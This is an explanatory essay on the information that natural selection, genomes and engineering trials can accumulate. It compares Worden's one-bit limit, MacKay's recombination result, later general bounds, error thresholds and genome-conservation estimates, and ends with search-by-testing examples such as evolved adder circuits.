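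With recombination, each child takes about half its genes from each parent. On average the children are as good as their parents, so reshuffling creates variety without the damage that mutation does. In a random population the number of good genes has a standard deviation of √G/2, and the fitter half is therefore better than average by about 0.4√G genes. Selection narrows the spread somewhat, and recombination restores most of it. After the first few generations the gain settles at

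gain in good genes = 0.62 × √(G·f(1 − f))

Starting from random genes, the population gets all of them right in about 2.5√G generations. For 10,000 genes, that means 250 generations instead of 10,000, or 40 bits per generation on average.

The reasoning behind the family-size limit does not apply when organisms recombine their genes, because no single type has to multiply until it takes over. Useful mutations from different organisms can spread at the same time instead of displacing each other.

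### Potter's simulation, and two ways to count

Potter (2026), a writer on technology and construction, simulated a small version of this comparison in *Biological Evolution and Information Acquisition*. He started with 100 creatures that each had 200 genes, about half of them good. In the asexual version, every creature had two children, and each gene had a 0.2 per cent chance of flipping. In the sexual version, the creatures paired up at random and each pair had four children. Both versions kept the best 100 of the 200 children. With mutation alone, the creatures averaged 187 good genes after 200 generations, whereas with recombination they reached all 200 in 33 generations.

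MacKay's approximations fit these results well. For Potter's settings, they predict 187 good genes after 200 generations without recombination, and about 36 generations to reach 200 good genes with it. The exact match at 187 is partly luck, because the formula ignores variety in the starting population and assumes a large population.

Potter also ran a version with 1,000 genes and a 2 per cent mutation rate, which shows the damage from mutation more clearly. Each child has about 20 mutations. When 60 per cent of the genes are good, these mutations lower the average number of good genes by about 4, while selection raises it by about 4.5. After 50 generations the selected children were barely better than their parents.

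How many bits did the first asexual population gain? Potter counts in a straight line from 0 bits at 100 good genes, which chance would produce, to 200 bits at 200. Each extra good gene is worth 2 bits, so 187 good genes make 174 bits. An entropy count gives a different answer. If each gene has a 93.5 per cent chance of being good, the remaining uncertainty is 0.347 bits per gene, which leaves 0.653 bits gained:

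200 × (1 − 0.347) ≈ 131 bits

The improbability measure is close to the entropy count. The chance that a random genome has at least 187 good genes out of 200 is about one in 2^134, or 134 bits. The linear count is simple, but it does not measure how much selection has narrowed the possibilities, and it greatly overstates small improvements. A population with 110 good genes has gained 20 bits on the linear count but only 1.4 on the entropy count.

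| Average good genes out of 200 | Linear count | Entropy count |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 110 | 20 bits | 1.4 bits |
| 187 | 174 bits | 131 bits |
| 200 | 200 bits | 200 bits |

Over its 200 generations, the asexual population gained 0.87 bits per generation on the linear count and 0.65 on the entropy count. The sexual population gained about 6 bits per generation on either count, because the two give the same total once every gene is good. They differ in how they spread that total over the generations. In the first generation with recombination, the fitter half has about 5.6 more good genes than average, which is 11 bits on the linear count but less than half a bit on the entropy count. The entropy count rises slowly at first and then much faster, so someone who used it to measure only the first generation could conclude that the 1-bit limit held, although the population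 later exceeds that limit many times over.

### Worden's reply to MacKay

Worden calls additive fitness so unrealistic that the result has no bearing on living species. Whether a protein works depends on how its whole chain of amino acids folds, so changing DNA letters one at a time in any order cannot steadily improve it. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell needs an enzyme for every step, so fitness is at least a product of the contributions, and a single contribution of zero makes the product zero. Eyes and brains need many parts that fit together. Worden adds that a sum of G good or bad genes has only about G different values, so an enormous number of different organisms would have exactly the same fitness.

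The objection about proteins and organs is serious, but the one about products is weaker than it looks. Only the ranking of the offspring matters in MacKay's model, and taking logarithms turns a product into a sum without changing the ranking. Recombination therefore works just as well if every good gene multiplies fitness by 1.01. Problems arise when a gene is useless or harmful unless others are present. The identical fitnesses occur because the model gives every gene the same effect. Unequal effects would remove most of the ties, and the spread in fitness would still grow with √G as long as a few genes did not dominate.

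Worden also argues from the example of a new sense organ that needs 40 bits of design information and raises fitness by 20 per cent. The right combination would almost never arise by chance in one step, so it has to evolve in stages, say ten that each supply 4 bits and add 2 per cent to fitness. At the start of a stage, one organism in 16 has the right form by chance. With a 2 per cent advantage, that form needs about 130 generations to reach half the population. Ten stages take 1,300 generations, so selection gains about 0.03 bits per generation, and the time needed for useful mutations to appear would lower this rate further. Worden sees no way for sex to speed up the spread of a better form.

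The calculation assumes that the stages happen one after another. Worden's figure holds if each stage works only after the previous one is in place. If each stage were useful without the others, a recombining population could complete all ten in the same 130 generations and gain 0.3 bits per generation. The example doesn't show how often improvements depend on each other.

For a genome of a million positions, MacKay's result implies a gain of about 1,000 bits per generation. Worden also argues that a 40-bit trait could then evolve within a single generation, which is absurd. But in MacKay's model the gain is spread over all the genes. With a million genes, the share of each good variant rises by about 0.04 percentage points in the first generation. The 40 genes behind one trait would take about 2,500 generations to become universal, and the other genes would take about as long.

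MacKay attributed the disagreement to how the two models treat reproduction. In Worden's model a genotype has a fixed chance of leaving offspring, while in MacKay's an organism competes with the others alive at the time. Simple arithmetic suggests that this difference matters a great deal, though Worden calls it "a red herring". Suppose there are 10,000 genes, and an organism with all the good variants leaves twice as many offspring as one with none. Each gene then contributes an advantage of only about 0.007 per cent. Even without drift, good variants need some 66,000 generations to go from 50 to 99 per cent, a gain of about 0.14 bits per generation across all the genes. If the fitter half always breeds, however good the population has become, selection on each gene is much stronger. Real species probably face both kinds of selection. Frost kills birds that cannot keep warm, however many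 other birds there are, while nest sites go to the better competitors.

Worden applies the limit to the human brain. Animals with complex brains have existed for about half a billion years, or some 100 million generations. At a tenth of a bit per generation, the brain's design could contain at most about 10 million bits. The human brain grew rapidly only in the last 2 million years, so Worden concludes that humans share about 99 per cent of their brain design with other primates, and that language must have built mainly on existing abilities. If the useful changes were small and mostly independent, the limit would be far too low and would no longer establish this conclusion, though the conclusion might still be true for other reasons.

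### A general bound

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove a bound that does not require additive fitness. They imagine running a population many times from the same start, with and without selection. They define information as the relative entropy between the two distributions of outcomes, so a gene with the same distribution of outcomes either way contributes nothing.

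They define this quantity for the genotype frequencies in a population, for the genotype of a randomly chosen member, and for that member's phenotype. Information about the phenotype can never exceed information about the genotype, which can never exceed information about the population. A limit on information about the population therefore also applies to the phenotype, which meets Worden's demand for a measure of what organisms express.

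The bound uses the cost of selection, which is the variation in relative fitness that selection uses up in a generation. If x is the share of a genotype and w its fitness divided by the population average, then

C = Σ x·w·log₂ w

gain per generation ≤ k·N·C

N is the population size, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on the choice of both parents. The cost is zero when luck alone decides who breeds.

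The proof treats reproduction as a series of random draws. Without selection, every organism is equally likely to be drawn as a parent, but selection makes fitter organisms more likely to be drawn. C measures, in bits, how far the probabilities for one draw depart from the neutral ones. A generation takes kN draws, so selection changes it by kNC bits. Hledík and colleagues then add up these changes over time. Information about the final population cannot grow by more than this total, because some of the changes alter only the route the population takes and not where it ends up.

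Suppose the fitter half breeds and the other half does not. Members of the fitter half have a relative fitness of 2, and the rest have 0, so

C = ½ × 2 × log₂ 2 = 1 bit

For 100 organisms, the bound is 100 bits per generation without sex and 200 with it. Potter's populations, which bred in roughly this way, averaged far less, at 0.65 and 6 bits on the entropy count. Selection can also be much milder. If half the population has a relative fitness of 1.05 and the other half 0.95, selecting each parent takes only 0.0018 bits, but for 10,000 organisms with two selected parents each, the bound is still 36 bits per generation.

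Part of the gap between the bound and Potter's results comes from the difference between a population and a single genome. Suppose 10,000 recombining organisms have 10,000 genes, with the good variant of each gene at a 50% share, and the fitter half breeds once. The share of each good variant rises by about 0.4 percentage points, while drift alone would typically move it by 0.5 in either direction. The change in one gene is hard to tell from chance, but over 10,000 genes the evidence adds up to roughly 4,600 bits about the population. A genome drawn at random from that population has gained less than half a bit. The information about single genomes catches up only if selection continues in the same direction.

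### Why weak selection gets more for the same cost

A single new mutation shows how much efficiency can vary. In a population of 100 asexual organisms, the mutation has a 1 in 100 chance of reaching fixation by drift alone. If selection is so strong that only the organism with the mutation breeds, the mutation is certain to take over, a gain of log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. The cost of selection is also 6.6 bits, so selection gains one bit per unit of cost, a hundredth of what the bound allows.

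The rest of selection's effect is on how the mutation spreads. Without selection, a lucky mutation would have taken many generations to spread, and its share would have risen and fallen along the way. Strong selection forces all hundred draws to come out the same in a single generation, although the final result is only that the mutation took over.

Weak selection hardly changes the route. If it raises the mutation's chance of taking over from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent, the population gains less than a ten-thousandth of a bit, but the cost of selection is about a hundred times smaller than that. In the limit of very weak selection, Hledík and colleagues find that a population can gain up to N bits per unit of cost. A single gene under such weak selection is of little use, so the advantage matters only when a trait depends on very many genes.

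They also calculated a form of selection that weakens once a variant is common and unlikely to disappear. It reaches the same probability of fixation as constant selection at a considerably lower cost. Breeders face a related problem, because very strong selection can produce a quick response but reduce the long-term response by depleting genetic variety.

This helps to explain why the early limits were so strict. Hledík and colleagues point out that Kimura and Worden worked in deterministic settings, with no random drift for selection to bias slightly, and concluded that a population could gain no more information than the cost of selection. That limit is correct in the extreme case where one organism's descendants replace the rest of the population at once, but it is too strict by a factor of up to N when selection acts weakly on many genes.

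Estimates also differ because they measure cost differently. The load that Haldane and Kimura used is proportional to a variant's advantage, while C is roughly proportional to the square of that advantage. If half the population carries a variant with a 1 per cent advantage, the load is about 0.5 per cent, or 0.007 bits, which is some 400 times C. A figure for bits per unit of cost is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which measure it uses.

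For humans, the general bound is very loose. With an effective population size of 10,000 and a selection cost of 0.03 bits per generation, it would allow selection to gain 600 million bits in a million generations, a tenth of the genome's maximum capacity. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened. Some selection was probably strong and therefore inefficient, and changing conditions may have undone earlier gains.

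### Yudkowsky's 25 megabytes

The 1-bit limit had already led to a well-known mistake. In *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky (2007) used Worden's reasoning about family size to argue that the whole gene pool of a mammal species can gain at most about 1 bit per generation. He then tried to calculate the amount of useful DNA that selection could protect from copying errors.

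The calculation used a rule that geneticists sum up as "one mutation, one death". A mutation that kills every carrier disappears at once, while one that kills one carrier in 10,000 spreads to about 10,000 organisms before it causes a death. At equilibrium, either kind causes one death. Yudkowsky concluded that every useful DNA letter takes the same amount of selection to preserve. With about one error per 100 million letters copied and 1 bit of selection per generation, selection could preserve about 100 million letters. At 2 bits per letter, all the useful information in a human genome would fit into 25 megabytes.

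After readers pointed to MacKay's analysis, Yudkowsky wrote a program to test the claim. He simulated a sexual population in which each pair had four children and the best half survived, but did not get the result he expected. The programmer Wei Dai rewrote the program and found that the amount of information a population could support scaled with the inverse square of the mutation rate, rather than the inverse. At one error per 100 million letters, this rule would allow 10^16 letters, millions of times more than the human genome contains.

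According to a summary of the dispute on the LessWrong forum's wiki, the mistake was to assume that each death removes only one harmful mutation. Organisms differ in how many they carry, and if the average is M, those in the worse half of a randomly mating population carry on average about √M more than those in the better half. Eliminating the worse half therefore removes many mutations per death. The inverse-square result assumes that selection always eliminates exactly the worst organisms, which doesn't happen in any real environment, so 10^16 letters, like the earlier figure of 25 megabytes, is not an estimate of a real genome.

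Yudkowsky added a warning to the essay and asked people not to cite the calculation, but he withdrew only his own contribution. He still thought gains of around 1 bit per generation fitted the observed pace of evolution, since species do not visibly gain thousands of bits per generation. He also thought biologists had independent reasons to believe in some limit on complexity. The wiki summary concluded that Worden's limit "must either have been wrong, or required some additional assumptions". The later bound supports the second possibility, since the limit is about right when only one variant, or one tightly connected set of changes, spreads at a time.

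### Which bound to use

Suppose a population has 10,000 organisms and 10,000 genes, with one copy of each gene per organism. Except in Haldane's case, each pair has four offspring and the fitter half reproduces. The formulas give very different figures under these assumptions.

| Conditions | Formula | Bits per generation |
|---|---|---|
| New mutations replace old variants one at a time, and selective deaths take a tenth of each generation | Haldane's 300 generations, with Kimura's log₂(1/p₀) | 0.04 |
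| One type, or one set of changes that work only together, spreads at a time | Worden: at most log₂(b/2) | 1 |
| Many genes with independent effects, mutation but no recombination | MacKay: about 1 | 1 |
| Many genes with independent effects, free recombination, steady competition | MacKay: about 0.4√G on average | 40 |
| Any interaction between genes, information about the whole population | Hledík and colleagues: at most kNC | 20,000 |

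The last figure is an upper limit that holds under the widest conditions, so it is the one to use for ruling out claims about how much selection gained in a given time, but it is a poor estimate of the actual gain. MacKay's figures are estimates for an idealised population and suit traits such as height, where very many genes each have a small effect. Worden's limit is a better guide for a new enzyme or organ that needs several changes before it works at all, though the wait for the right mutations may keep the true rate well below that limit. A biologist who does not know how strongly the genes depend on each other should give both the 1-bit and the 40-bit figures, because family size and population size are not enough to determine which is closer to the true rate.

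## Estimating how much information a genome holds

Adding up the gains of past generations overstates the information in a genome today. Mutation keeps erasing what selection has gained, so much of the selection in any generation only preserves what is already there. Changing conditions can also make old gains useless, as when the ancestors of moles went underground and no longer needed good eyes. Biologists can estimate the present amount by calculating how much information selection can maintain against mutation, or by examining a genome to try to tell which of its letters selection has determined.

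### The error threshold

The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out the first limit on maintenance in the 1970s, for molecules that copied themselves before there were cells. Suppose that one sequence of L letters reproduces σ times as fast as every other sequence, and that copying gets each letter wrong with probability u. The chance of a perfect copy is (1 − u)^L, or about e^(−uL). The best sequence holds its place only if σ·e^(−uL) is greater than 1, so

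L < ln(σ)/u

Beyond this error threshold, the best sequence produces too few perfect copies to keep up with its competitors, and the population drifts among random sequences. Domingo and Perales (2019), in *Viral quasispecies*, give an error rate of about one in 10,000 letters for Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria. At that rate, a sequence with a twofold advantage can be at most about 6,900 letters long. Qβ is an RNA virus, and RNA viruses have genomes of 1,800 to 33,000 letters. Coronaviruses, which have some of the longest, also have a proofreading mechanism that makes their copying about 15 times as accurate. Accuracy affects the maximum length far more than the size of the advantage does, because raising σ from two to a thousand allows only ten times the length.

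For the origin of life, the threshold creates a vicious circle that *Hypercycle* calls Eigen's paradox. Accurate copying needs proteins, proteins need long genomes, and long genomes need accurate copying.

The classic calculation assumes that all imperfect sequences are equally fit, as *Quasispecies Made Simple* explains. Under this assumption, selection cannot favour a sequence with one error over one with a thousand. The threshold is therefore a limit on the parts of a genome that have to be exactly right.

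### Selection as a way to send a message

Watkins (2008), in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, used a thought experiment about two geneticists to define the information in genomes that can work despite many errors. Alice is in prison and wants to send Bob a message, but she can only breed fruit flies in her cell and choose which ones reproduce. On an agreed day she releases the last generation, and Bob catches one fly, reads its genome and decodes the message. The message cannot arise by chance, so the amount Alice can send measures how much information selection can put into a genome. Bob may catch only one fly because every member of a species has to carry the instructions for building its own kind.

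Watkins's model is close to MacKay's, with a good site now being one that matches Alice's chosen sequence. A genome has L sites, mutation flips each with probability u, and the better half of the population breeds. If L is below about 0.69/u, most of the flies can be perfect copies and the message is L bits long, which is Eigen's limit again. In longer genomes the match is imperfect. If p is the share of sites that match, mutation lowers p by 2u(p − ½) in each generation. With free recombination, selection raises it by about 0.8√(p(1 − p)/L). As the genome gets longer, the balance point falls towards ½ and each site holds less information, but the total keeps rising towards a ceiling:

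capacity with recombination ≈ 0.115/u² bits

If u is one in 1,000, a genome that relies on perfect copies can hold at most 690 bits. A genome of a million sites would match Alice's sequence at only 69 per cent of sites but hold about 100,000 bits. Wei Dai had found the same inverse-square rule with a program during the dispute over Yudkowsky's 25-megabyte figure.

Without recombination, the maximum is only of the order of log N/u for N organisms, or thousands of bits in this example, even if Alice breeds each generation from the single best fly. An asexual population could match the sexual one only if its size grew exponentially with 1/u, which is impossible at low mutation rates.

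Watkins accepts Eigen's limit for basic parts of the cell, but suggests that the instructions for regulating genes and building a body could be spread over very many sites. It was still unknown whether natural selection produces such diffuse codes. The capacity is also a maximum under the most favourable kind of fitness, and the model lets each site in a child's genome come from a different parent. Watkins's simulations with two parents per child gave a somewhat lower capacity.

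### What it costs to keep information

Hledík and colleagues, who proved the general bound on accumulation, also calculated how much information a given cost of selection can maintain. Strong selection removes each harmful mutation as soon as it appears, so a site with two variants holds a full bit. A population of N organisms has about Nu new mutations at that site per generation, and removing each one adds about 1/(N ln 2) to the cost of selection. One unit of cost therefore maintains ln 2/u bits.

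Weak selection makes the better variant only slightly more likely than the other. Information and cost then both shrink with the square of the better variant's advantage, and their ratio approaches N/(u(1 + 4Nu)) bits per unit of cost. If mutations are rare, this is roughly N times the ratio under strong selection.

A simulation tested whether the result holds for many sites together. It modelled 40 organisms with 1,000 sites, free recombination and a mutation rate of 0.0005. Each good variant raised fitness by 1 per cent. Chance alone would give an organism about 500 good variants, plus or minus 16. With selection, the number settled much higher, and the distribution differed from the chance distribution by 88 bits. Maintaining those 88 bits took 0.0012 bits of selection per generation. Strong selection on separate sites would have needed about 50 times as much.

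The same simulation shows that a population can hold far less information than past selection could have added. Once the population had settled, Hledík and colleagues ran it for another 200,000 generations. Under their accumulation bound, selection in that period could have added up to 19,000 bits, but the population still held 88 bits.

Each site holds only 0.088 bits, which corresponds to having the good variant about 67 per cent of the time. But an organism has around 670 good variants in total, about eleven standard deviations above chance. A trait that depends on the total, as height roughly does, is therefore well specified even though no single site is. If the population evolved again from the start, it would reach about the same height with a different mixture of variants, and two genomes from separate runs would differ at about 44 per cent of their sites.

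Sites in real genomes interfere with each other more than these did. Without recombination, the simulated populations maintained less information at any given cost of selection, and extremely strong selection maintained less than moderate selection because it removed useful variation at other sites. For most real species, N/u is much larger than the size of the genome, so the formula for weak selection rarely sets the limit. Hledík and colleagues give no figure for any real organism.

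### Counting selected letters in human DNA

The usual way to get such a figure is to look for purifying selection, which is selection against changes to something that already works. Geneticists compare related species and look for letters that have changed less than expected since the species separated. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How Can We Measure the Information Created by Natural Selection?*, set out the simplest calculation for humans before criticising it. Writing down one human genome takes about 700 megabytes at 2 bits per letter, and at least 7 per cent of it is under purifying selection:

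0.07 × 700 = 49 megabytes

This is 392 million bits, enough for the text of about 80 books.

The percentage of the genome under selection is uncertain. Peck and Waxman cite *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (Rands, Meader and colleagues, 2014), which found that selected DNA outside genes turns over quickly, so comparisons of distant species miss some of it. *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens* (Ponting, 2023) reports a newer estimate from 240 mammals of at least 11.6 per cent, or 332 million letters, which would raise the count to 83 megabytes. But researchers can identify only some of those letters individually. In *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease*, Sullivan, Meadows and colleagues (2023) set a threshold meant to keep false positives to 5 per cent, and about 101 million letters passed it. Those letters alone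 would make 25 megabytes, which matches Yudkowsky's withdrawn figure only by coincidence.

Even if we knew exactly which letters were under selection, the estimate would still assume that each holds 2 bits. Hledík and colleagues point out that selected regions probably hold less than 2 bits per letter, because other sequences could often perform the same function. Regions without detectable selection might hold a lot of information in total, as the 1,000 weakly selected sites did.

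### When every site interacts

Peck and Waxman's main objection concerns epistasis, where a gene's effect depends on which other genes are present. They illustrate it with the NK model, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman and colleagues developed in the late 1980s. In this model, a genome has N sites, and the effect of each site depends on K others. Every member of the population starts with the same random genome. Mutations then arise one at a time, spreading if they raise fitness and disappearing if they lower it. Evolution stops at a local optimum, a genome that any single change would make worse.

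A genome of 5 million letters is typical for a bacterium. If the sites do not interact, each has one best letter regardless of the others. About a quarter of the letters are right by chance, and selection replaces the other 3.75 million, leaving the population with the best possible genome.

If every site interacts with every other, changing one letter produces a fitness unrelated to the old one. Each useful change typically cuts the share of genomes that are better still by a factor of about 2.7. For a genome of L letters, evolution stops after about ln(3L − 1) useful changes, when no single change is an improvement. That is about 17 changes for this genome, which has 15 million possible single changes, and about 23 for a genome of 3 billion letters.

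At that point changing any of the 5 million letters lowers fitness, so all of them are under purifying selection and the simple count gives 10 million bits. But selection changed only about one letter in 300,000, and the rest of the sequence is as random as it was at the start.

Peck and Waxman check this with a version of Watkins's test, in which the sender chooses the fitness of every genome and the receiver examines the genome that evolves. Without interactions, the sender can transmit 10 million bits. With maximal interactions, about one genome in 15 million is a local optimum and the sender cannot control which optimum the population reaches, so the sender can transmit only about 24 bits.

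Even an enormous population may not escape a poor local optimum. In a sexual population, recombination breaks up a better genome that differs from the current one at several sites. Peck and Waxman prove that even an infinite population stays where it is unless some genome with m differences is at least 2^(m−1) times as fit as the current one. A genome with ten differences would have to be at least 512 times as fit.

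Peck and Waxman's example shows that conservation alone cannot establish the 49-megabyte figure. The 240 mammals inherited their DNA from a common ancestor, so they may share a letter because selection once favoured it over the alternatives, or because chance put it there and later changes came to depend on it. The example does not show that the figure is too high by a factor of 400,000, because letters in real genomes do not all interact strongly with one another, and Peck and Waxman acknowledge that an organism with a random genome would not survive.

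### Reproductive information and physical complexity

Peck and Waxman propose to measure how a type of organism ranks among all possible types. Imagine giving each type a code word made of 0s and 1s. One method hands out the words at random, and another gives the shortest words to the fittest types. Reproductive information is the average number of digits that the second method saves for the type in question. It always lies within 4 bits of

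log₂(Ω/Q)

where Ω is the number of possible types and Q is the number at least as fit as this one. The expression is Yudkowsky's improbability measure, with fitness as the ranking and all types equally likely as the baseline. For 5 million letters without interactions, the best genome scores 10 million bits. A typical local optimum with maximal interactions scores only about 24. Letters that have no effect add nothing, because they multiply Ω and Q by the same factor.

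Finding Q is difficult. Ten letters alone have more than a million combinations, and a biologist would need to know the fitness of each. Peck and Waxman suggest ranking bodies and behaviour instead, but the result then depends on the choice of scale. In their example, the ideal mating call has a loudness of 20 decibels, the possible range runs from 0 to 120, and one male calls at 19.9. The information in this call is 9.2 bits if loudness is measured in decibels, but 37.7 bits if it is measured in watts per square metre. Peck and Waxman have proved that nearly every one-dimensional trait has one especially natural scale, but they have no such proof for traits with several dimensions.

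Adami, Ofria and Collier (2000), in *Evolution of Biological Complexity*, use a measure that needs only sequences. Physical complexity is the amount of information a genome holds about its environment. They estimate it by subtracting the entropy H of each site, measured across a population, from the length of the genome:

C = L − Σ H(i)

The unit of complexity is one fully determined letter of DNA, or 2 bits. A site that never varies contributes 1 and a site that varies freely contributes 0. The result applies only to a particular environment. For example, a bacterium that causes a pneumonia-like disease has an estimated complexity of nearly a million letters in the nose and close to zero in most other places, because it cannot survive there.

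Researchers tested the measure in Avida, a system in which computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. In a population of 3,600 programs with 100 instructions each, one innovation raised complexity by about 6 instructions within 203 generations. The measure overestimated complexity after each innovation because the successful program had spread so fast that all its descendants still shared its useless instructions. Those instructions looked important until mutation had varied them.

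Physical complexity gives partial credit to a site that tolerates some letters but not others, unlike the 49-megabyte count. But adding up the sites separately ignores the connections between them. In the transfer RNA that Adami analysed, position 28 pairs with position 42, and the letter at one completely determines the letter at the other. The two positions appear to hold 0.47 bits in total when measured separately, but they hold about 2.2 bits as a pair. In the NK model, the estimate is too high instead, because a population stuck on a poor local optimum has no variation and so receives the maximum score.

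Adami and colleagues knew that interactions were a problem and dealt with them in an appendix. Peck and Waxman note that the appendix also includes a quantity very similar to log₂(Ω/Q). The two groups disagree more about whether the convenient measure is good enough than about which measure is ideal.

Peck and Waxman also criticise the measure that Hledík and colleagues use, because its baseline depends on mutation. Suppose there are only two possible genotypes, and mutation alone would produce the fitter one once in 1,000 times. If selection spreads the fitter one to the whole population, the measure gives 10 bits, although a choice between two types cannot convey more than 1. Both figures are defensible because they use different baselines. The same is true of Kimura's figure of 13.3 bits for a change to a DNA letter that can hold only 2.

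### From a genome back to the work of selection

Human DNA can hold at most about 700 megabytes of information, at 2 bits per letter, however long selection has acted on it. It is much harder to infer from a genome how much selection it has undergone. Adami estimated the information in the homeodomain, a stretch of 57 amino acids, in rodents and in primates. The results were 25.3 and 25.4, on a scale where one fully determined amino acid counts as 1, and the difference is within the margin of error. Selection must have kept removing harmful mutations in both groups since they separated about 100 million years ago, but it produced no measurable difference in information between them.

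The total also does not show when selection produced it. Humans inherited most of their conserved DNA from much older ancestors, so dividing 49 megabytes by the number of human generations would attribute the effects of earlier selection to recent selection. An estimate for a particular period needs measurements from its beginning and end, and even then the difference is only the net gain after losses.

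## Estimating what designers and machine training learn from each trial

Engineers and programmers often know how many candidates they tested and what each test showed, so we can add up the information from each trial. Biologists have no such record for the ancestors of birds and have to infer past selection from finished genomes.

### What a pass-or-fail test can teach

The simplest test reports only whether a candidate passed. If the chance of passing is p, the average information in the result, in bits, is its entropy:

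H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail test gives 1 bit of information when the chance of passing is even. When the chance is one in a thousand, it gives an average of about 0.011 bits. A pass would then give about 10 bits, but 999 tests out of 1,000 fail, and each failure gives only 0.0014 bits because the tester expected it.

| Chance of passing | Bits per test, at most | Tests needed to gain 10 bits |
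|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 | about 21 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 | about 880 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00002 | about 470,000 |

The formula is symmetrical, so a test that nearly every candidate passes is as uninformative as one that nearly every candidate fails. An engineer who loads a beam only with weights it will certainly bear learns almost nothing about its strength. H(p) is also an upper limit, and a tester who forgets the result or tries the same failed candidate again learns less.

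Designers can learn more from a measurement than from a pass-or-fail result. If a wind-tunnel balance distinguishes a hundred equally likely levels of lift, one reading gives 6.6 bits, though some of those bits may be irrelevant to whether the aircraft will fly.

### Feedback on parts

A bicycle lock with five dials of ten digits has 100,000 combinations, so opening it takes 16.6 bits of information. If the lock gives no sign until all five digits are right, a thief needs about 50,000 tries on average and learns 0.0002 bits from the first. If the lock is worn and each dial clicks at its correct digit, the thief can work on one dial at a time and needs at most 50 tries, or 27.5 on average. If a light beside each dial showed when its digit was right, the thief could test all five dials at once, setting every dial to 0, then every dial to 1, and so on, and would open the lock within ten tries.

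The combination is equally improbable in all these cases, which differ only in how much each test reveals. (Recombination gives natural selection some of the same advantage, because it tests a gene alongside many different sets of other genes.) But a dial can click only if its correct digit does not depend on the other dials. If turning one dial changed the correct digits on the rest, the thief would have to search whole combinations again.

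### Adders built from smaller circuits

*The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (Arthur and Polak, 2004) describes a search that gets feedback on useful parts. The program started with one component, the NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both of its inputs are 1. At each step it wired together between 2 and 12 existing circuits at random. It then checked the new circuit against more than 80 "needs", such as comparing or adding two numbers, each with a truth table that listed the correct output for every possible input. The program kept the circuit if it had fewer wrong entries than the best one so far, or if it did the same job with cheaper parts. Every circuit it kept became a component for later ones.

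Within 250,000 steps, the program had produced circuits as complex as a 4-bit adder, which adds two four-digit binary numbers. When Arthur and Polak cut the list to 13 goals related to addition, the program produced an 8-bit adder within 64,000 steps. With the full list, some runs needed more than 675,000 steps to produce even a 4-bit adder, though they also produced a wider range of other circuits.

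In *An Experiment in Evolution*, Arthur describes long periods of little progress followed by the sudden appearance of a key circuit. A full adder, which adds two binary digits and a carried digit, might appear after 32,000 steps, and adders for longer numbers would soon follow.

There are more than 10^177,554 possible truth tables with 16 inputs and 9 outputs, and only one of them is 8-bit addition. If all tables are equally likely, finding it takes 589,824 bits. Potter calculated in 2026 that finding an 8-bit adder made of 68 gates takes only 853 bits. His figure is lower because nearly all of those truth tables would need far more than 68 gates, so a search among small circuits never considers them. Potter's figure is more useful to a builder, although it assumes that a small circuit can add.

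If the builder wires up all 68 gates at random and tests only the finished circuit, each attempt yields less than 0.000001 bits by Potter's estimate. The true figure is far lower, about 10^−254 bits by the entropy formula, because the chance of success is one in 2^853. If the builder can instead get the circuit right gate by gate, each attempt yields about 0.003 bits. A rough check gives a similar figure: an average gate accounts for 12.5 of the 853 bits, so a random guess at one gate succeeds about once in 6,000 attempts and yields 0.002 bits. At 0.003 bits per attempt, the whole adder would take about 280,000 attempts, compared with about 10^257 if the builder tests only complete circuits.

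Gate-by-gate feedback is a generous assumption, because a single correct gate in an unfinished adder does nothing useful, and only someone who already had the circuit diagram could confirm that it was right. Arthur and Polak's program received feedback only on larger parts that performed, or nearly performed, a function on the list.

When Arthur and Polak removed the full adder from the list of 13 goals, the program failed to find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps. A full adder's truth table has eight rows with two outputs each, so it takes only 16 bits to write down. With those 16 bits, which the experimenters supplied, the program succeeded within tens of thousands of steps. Random truth tables of a similar size were less useful as stepping stones, and the program often could not build circuits for complicated random tables. The method depends on goals whose solutions share repeating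 patterns, as long additions do.

Arthur concludes that radar might not have developed without radio and the need for radio communication. Similarly, he argues that the eye might not have evolved without simpler light-sensitive structures that were already useful. The analogy is reasonable, but in the simulation two people who knew how to build an adder wrote the list of needs that made the intermediate steps useful, and no one did this for the ancestors of vertebrates.

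### Knowledge that comes before the first trial

Human engineers usually use models to reject most candidate designs without building them. If one design in 1,024 works, finding it takes 10 bits. A maker who tests designs at random needs about a thousand prototypes, while an engineer whose equations eliminate all but two candidates needs at most two.

The prototypes supplied 1 of the engineer's 10 bits between them, and the other 9 came from the equations. Crediting all 10 to the prototypes would imply a gain of at least 5 bits per trial, but a pass-or-fail test can yield at most 1. The same check works for any project with a known number of pass-or-fail tests. If the bits achieved exceed the bits that the tests could have supplied, the difference must have come from knowledge the designer already had.

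Acquiring that knowledge also took work, though often somebody else had done it. Potter (2026), in *Technology as a Search Problem*, describes how physics and the example of birds had narrowed the search for a flying machine before anybody succeeded. Inventors already knew they needed lifting surfaces, a source of thrust and a means of control, and roughly how to arrange them. To suggest how large the search would be without such knowledge, Potter quotes the economist Matt Clancy, who counted 272 named equations on Wikipedia. If an invention can either use or ignore the regularity each equation describes, there are 2^272 combinations of principles, and choosing one at random would take 272 bits, though inventors have always had some help in making that choice.

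Potter attributes much of the Wright brothers' success to their skill at gathering information. Their wind tunnel shows how difficult it is to count trials. If the one or two hundred model wings they tested in it count as trials of the 1902 glider, the number of trials rises from a handful of gliders to a couple of hundred. Lilienthal's glides might also count, and perhaps the storks he studied.

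Stored knowledge also transfers between problems. A table of lift measurements can help with the design of every later wing. If the table took 1,000 measurements and engineers use it for 100 aircraft, each design's share is 10 measurements. Nobody could have known that share in advance, because it depended on how many aircraft would follow. A fair comparison should therefore count the trials for the design itself and separately estimate the earlier work behind it. The same applies to a bird, since a count of recent generations leaves out nearly all the trials behind its genome.

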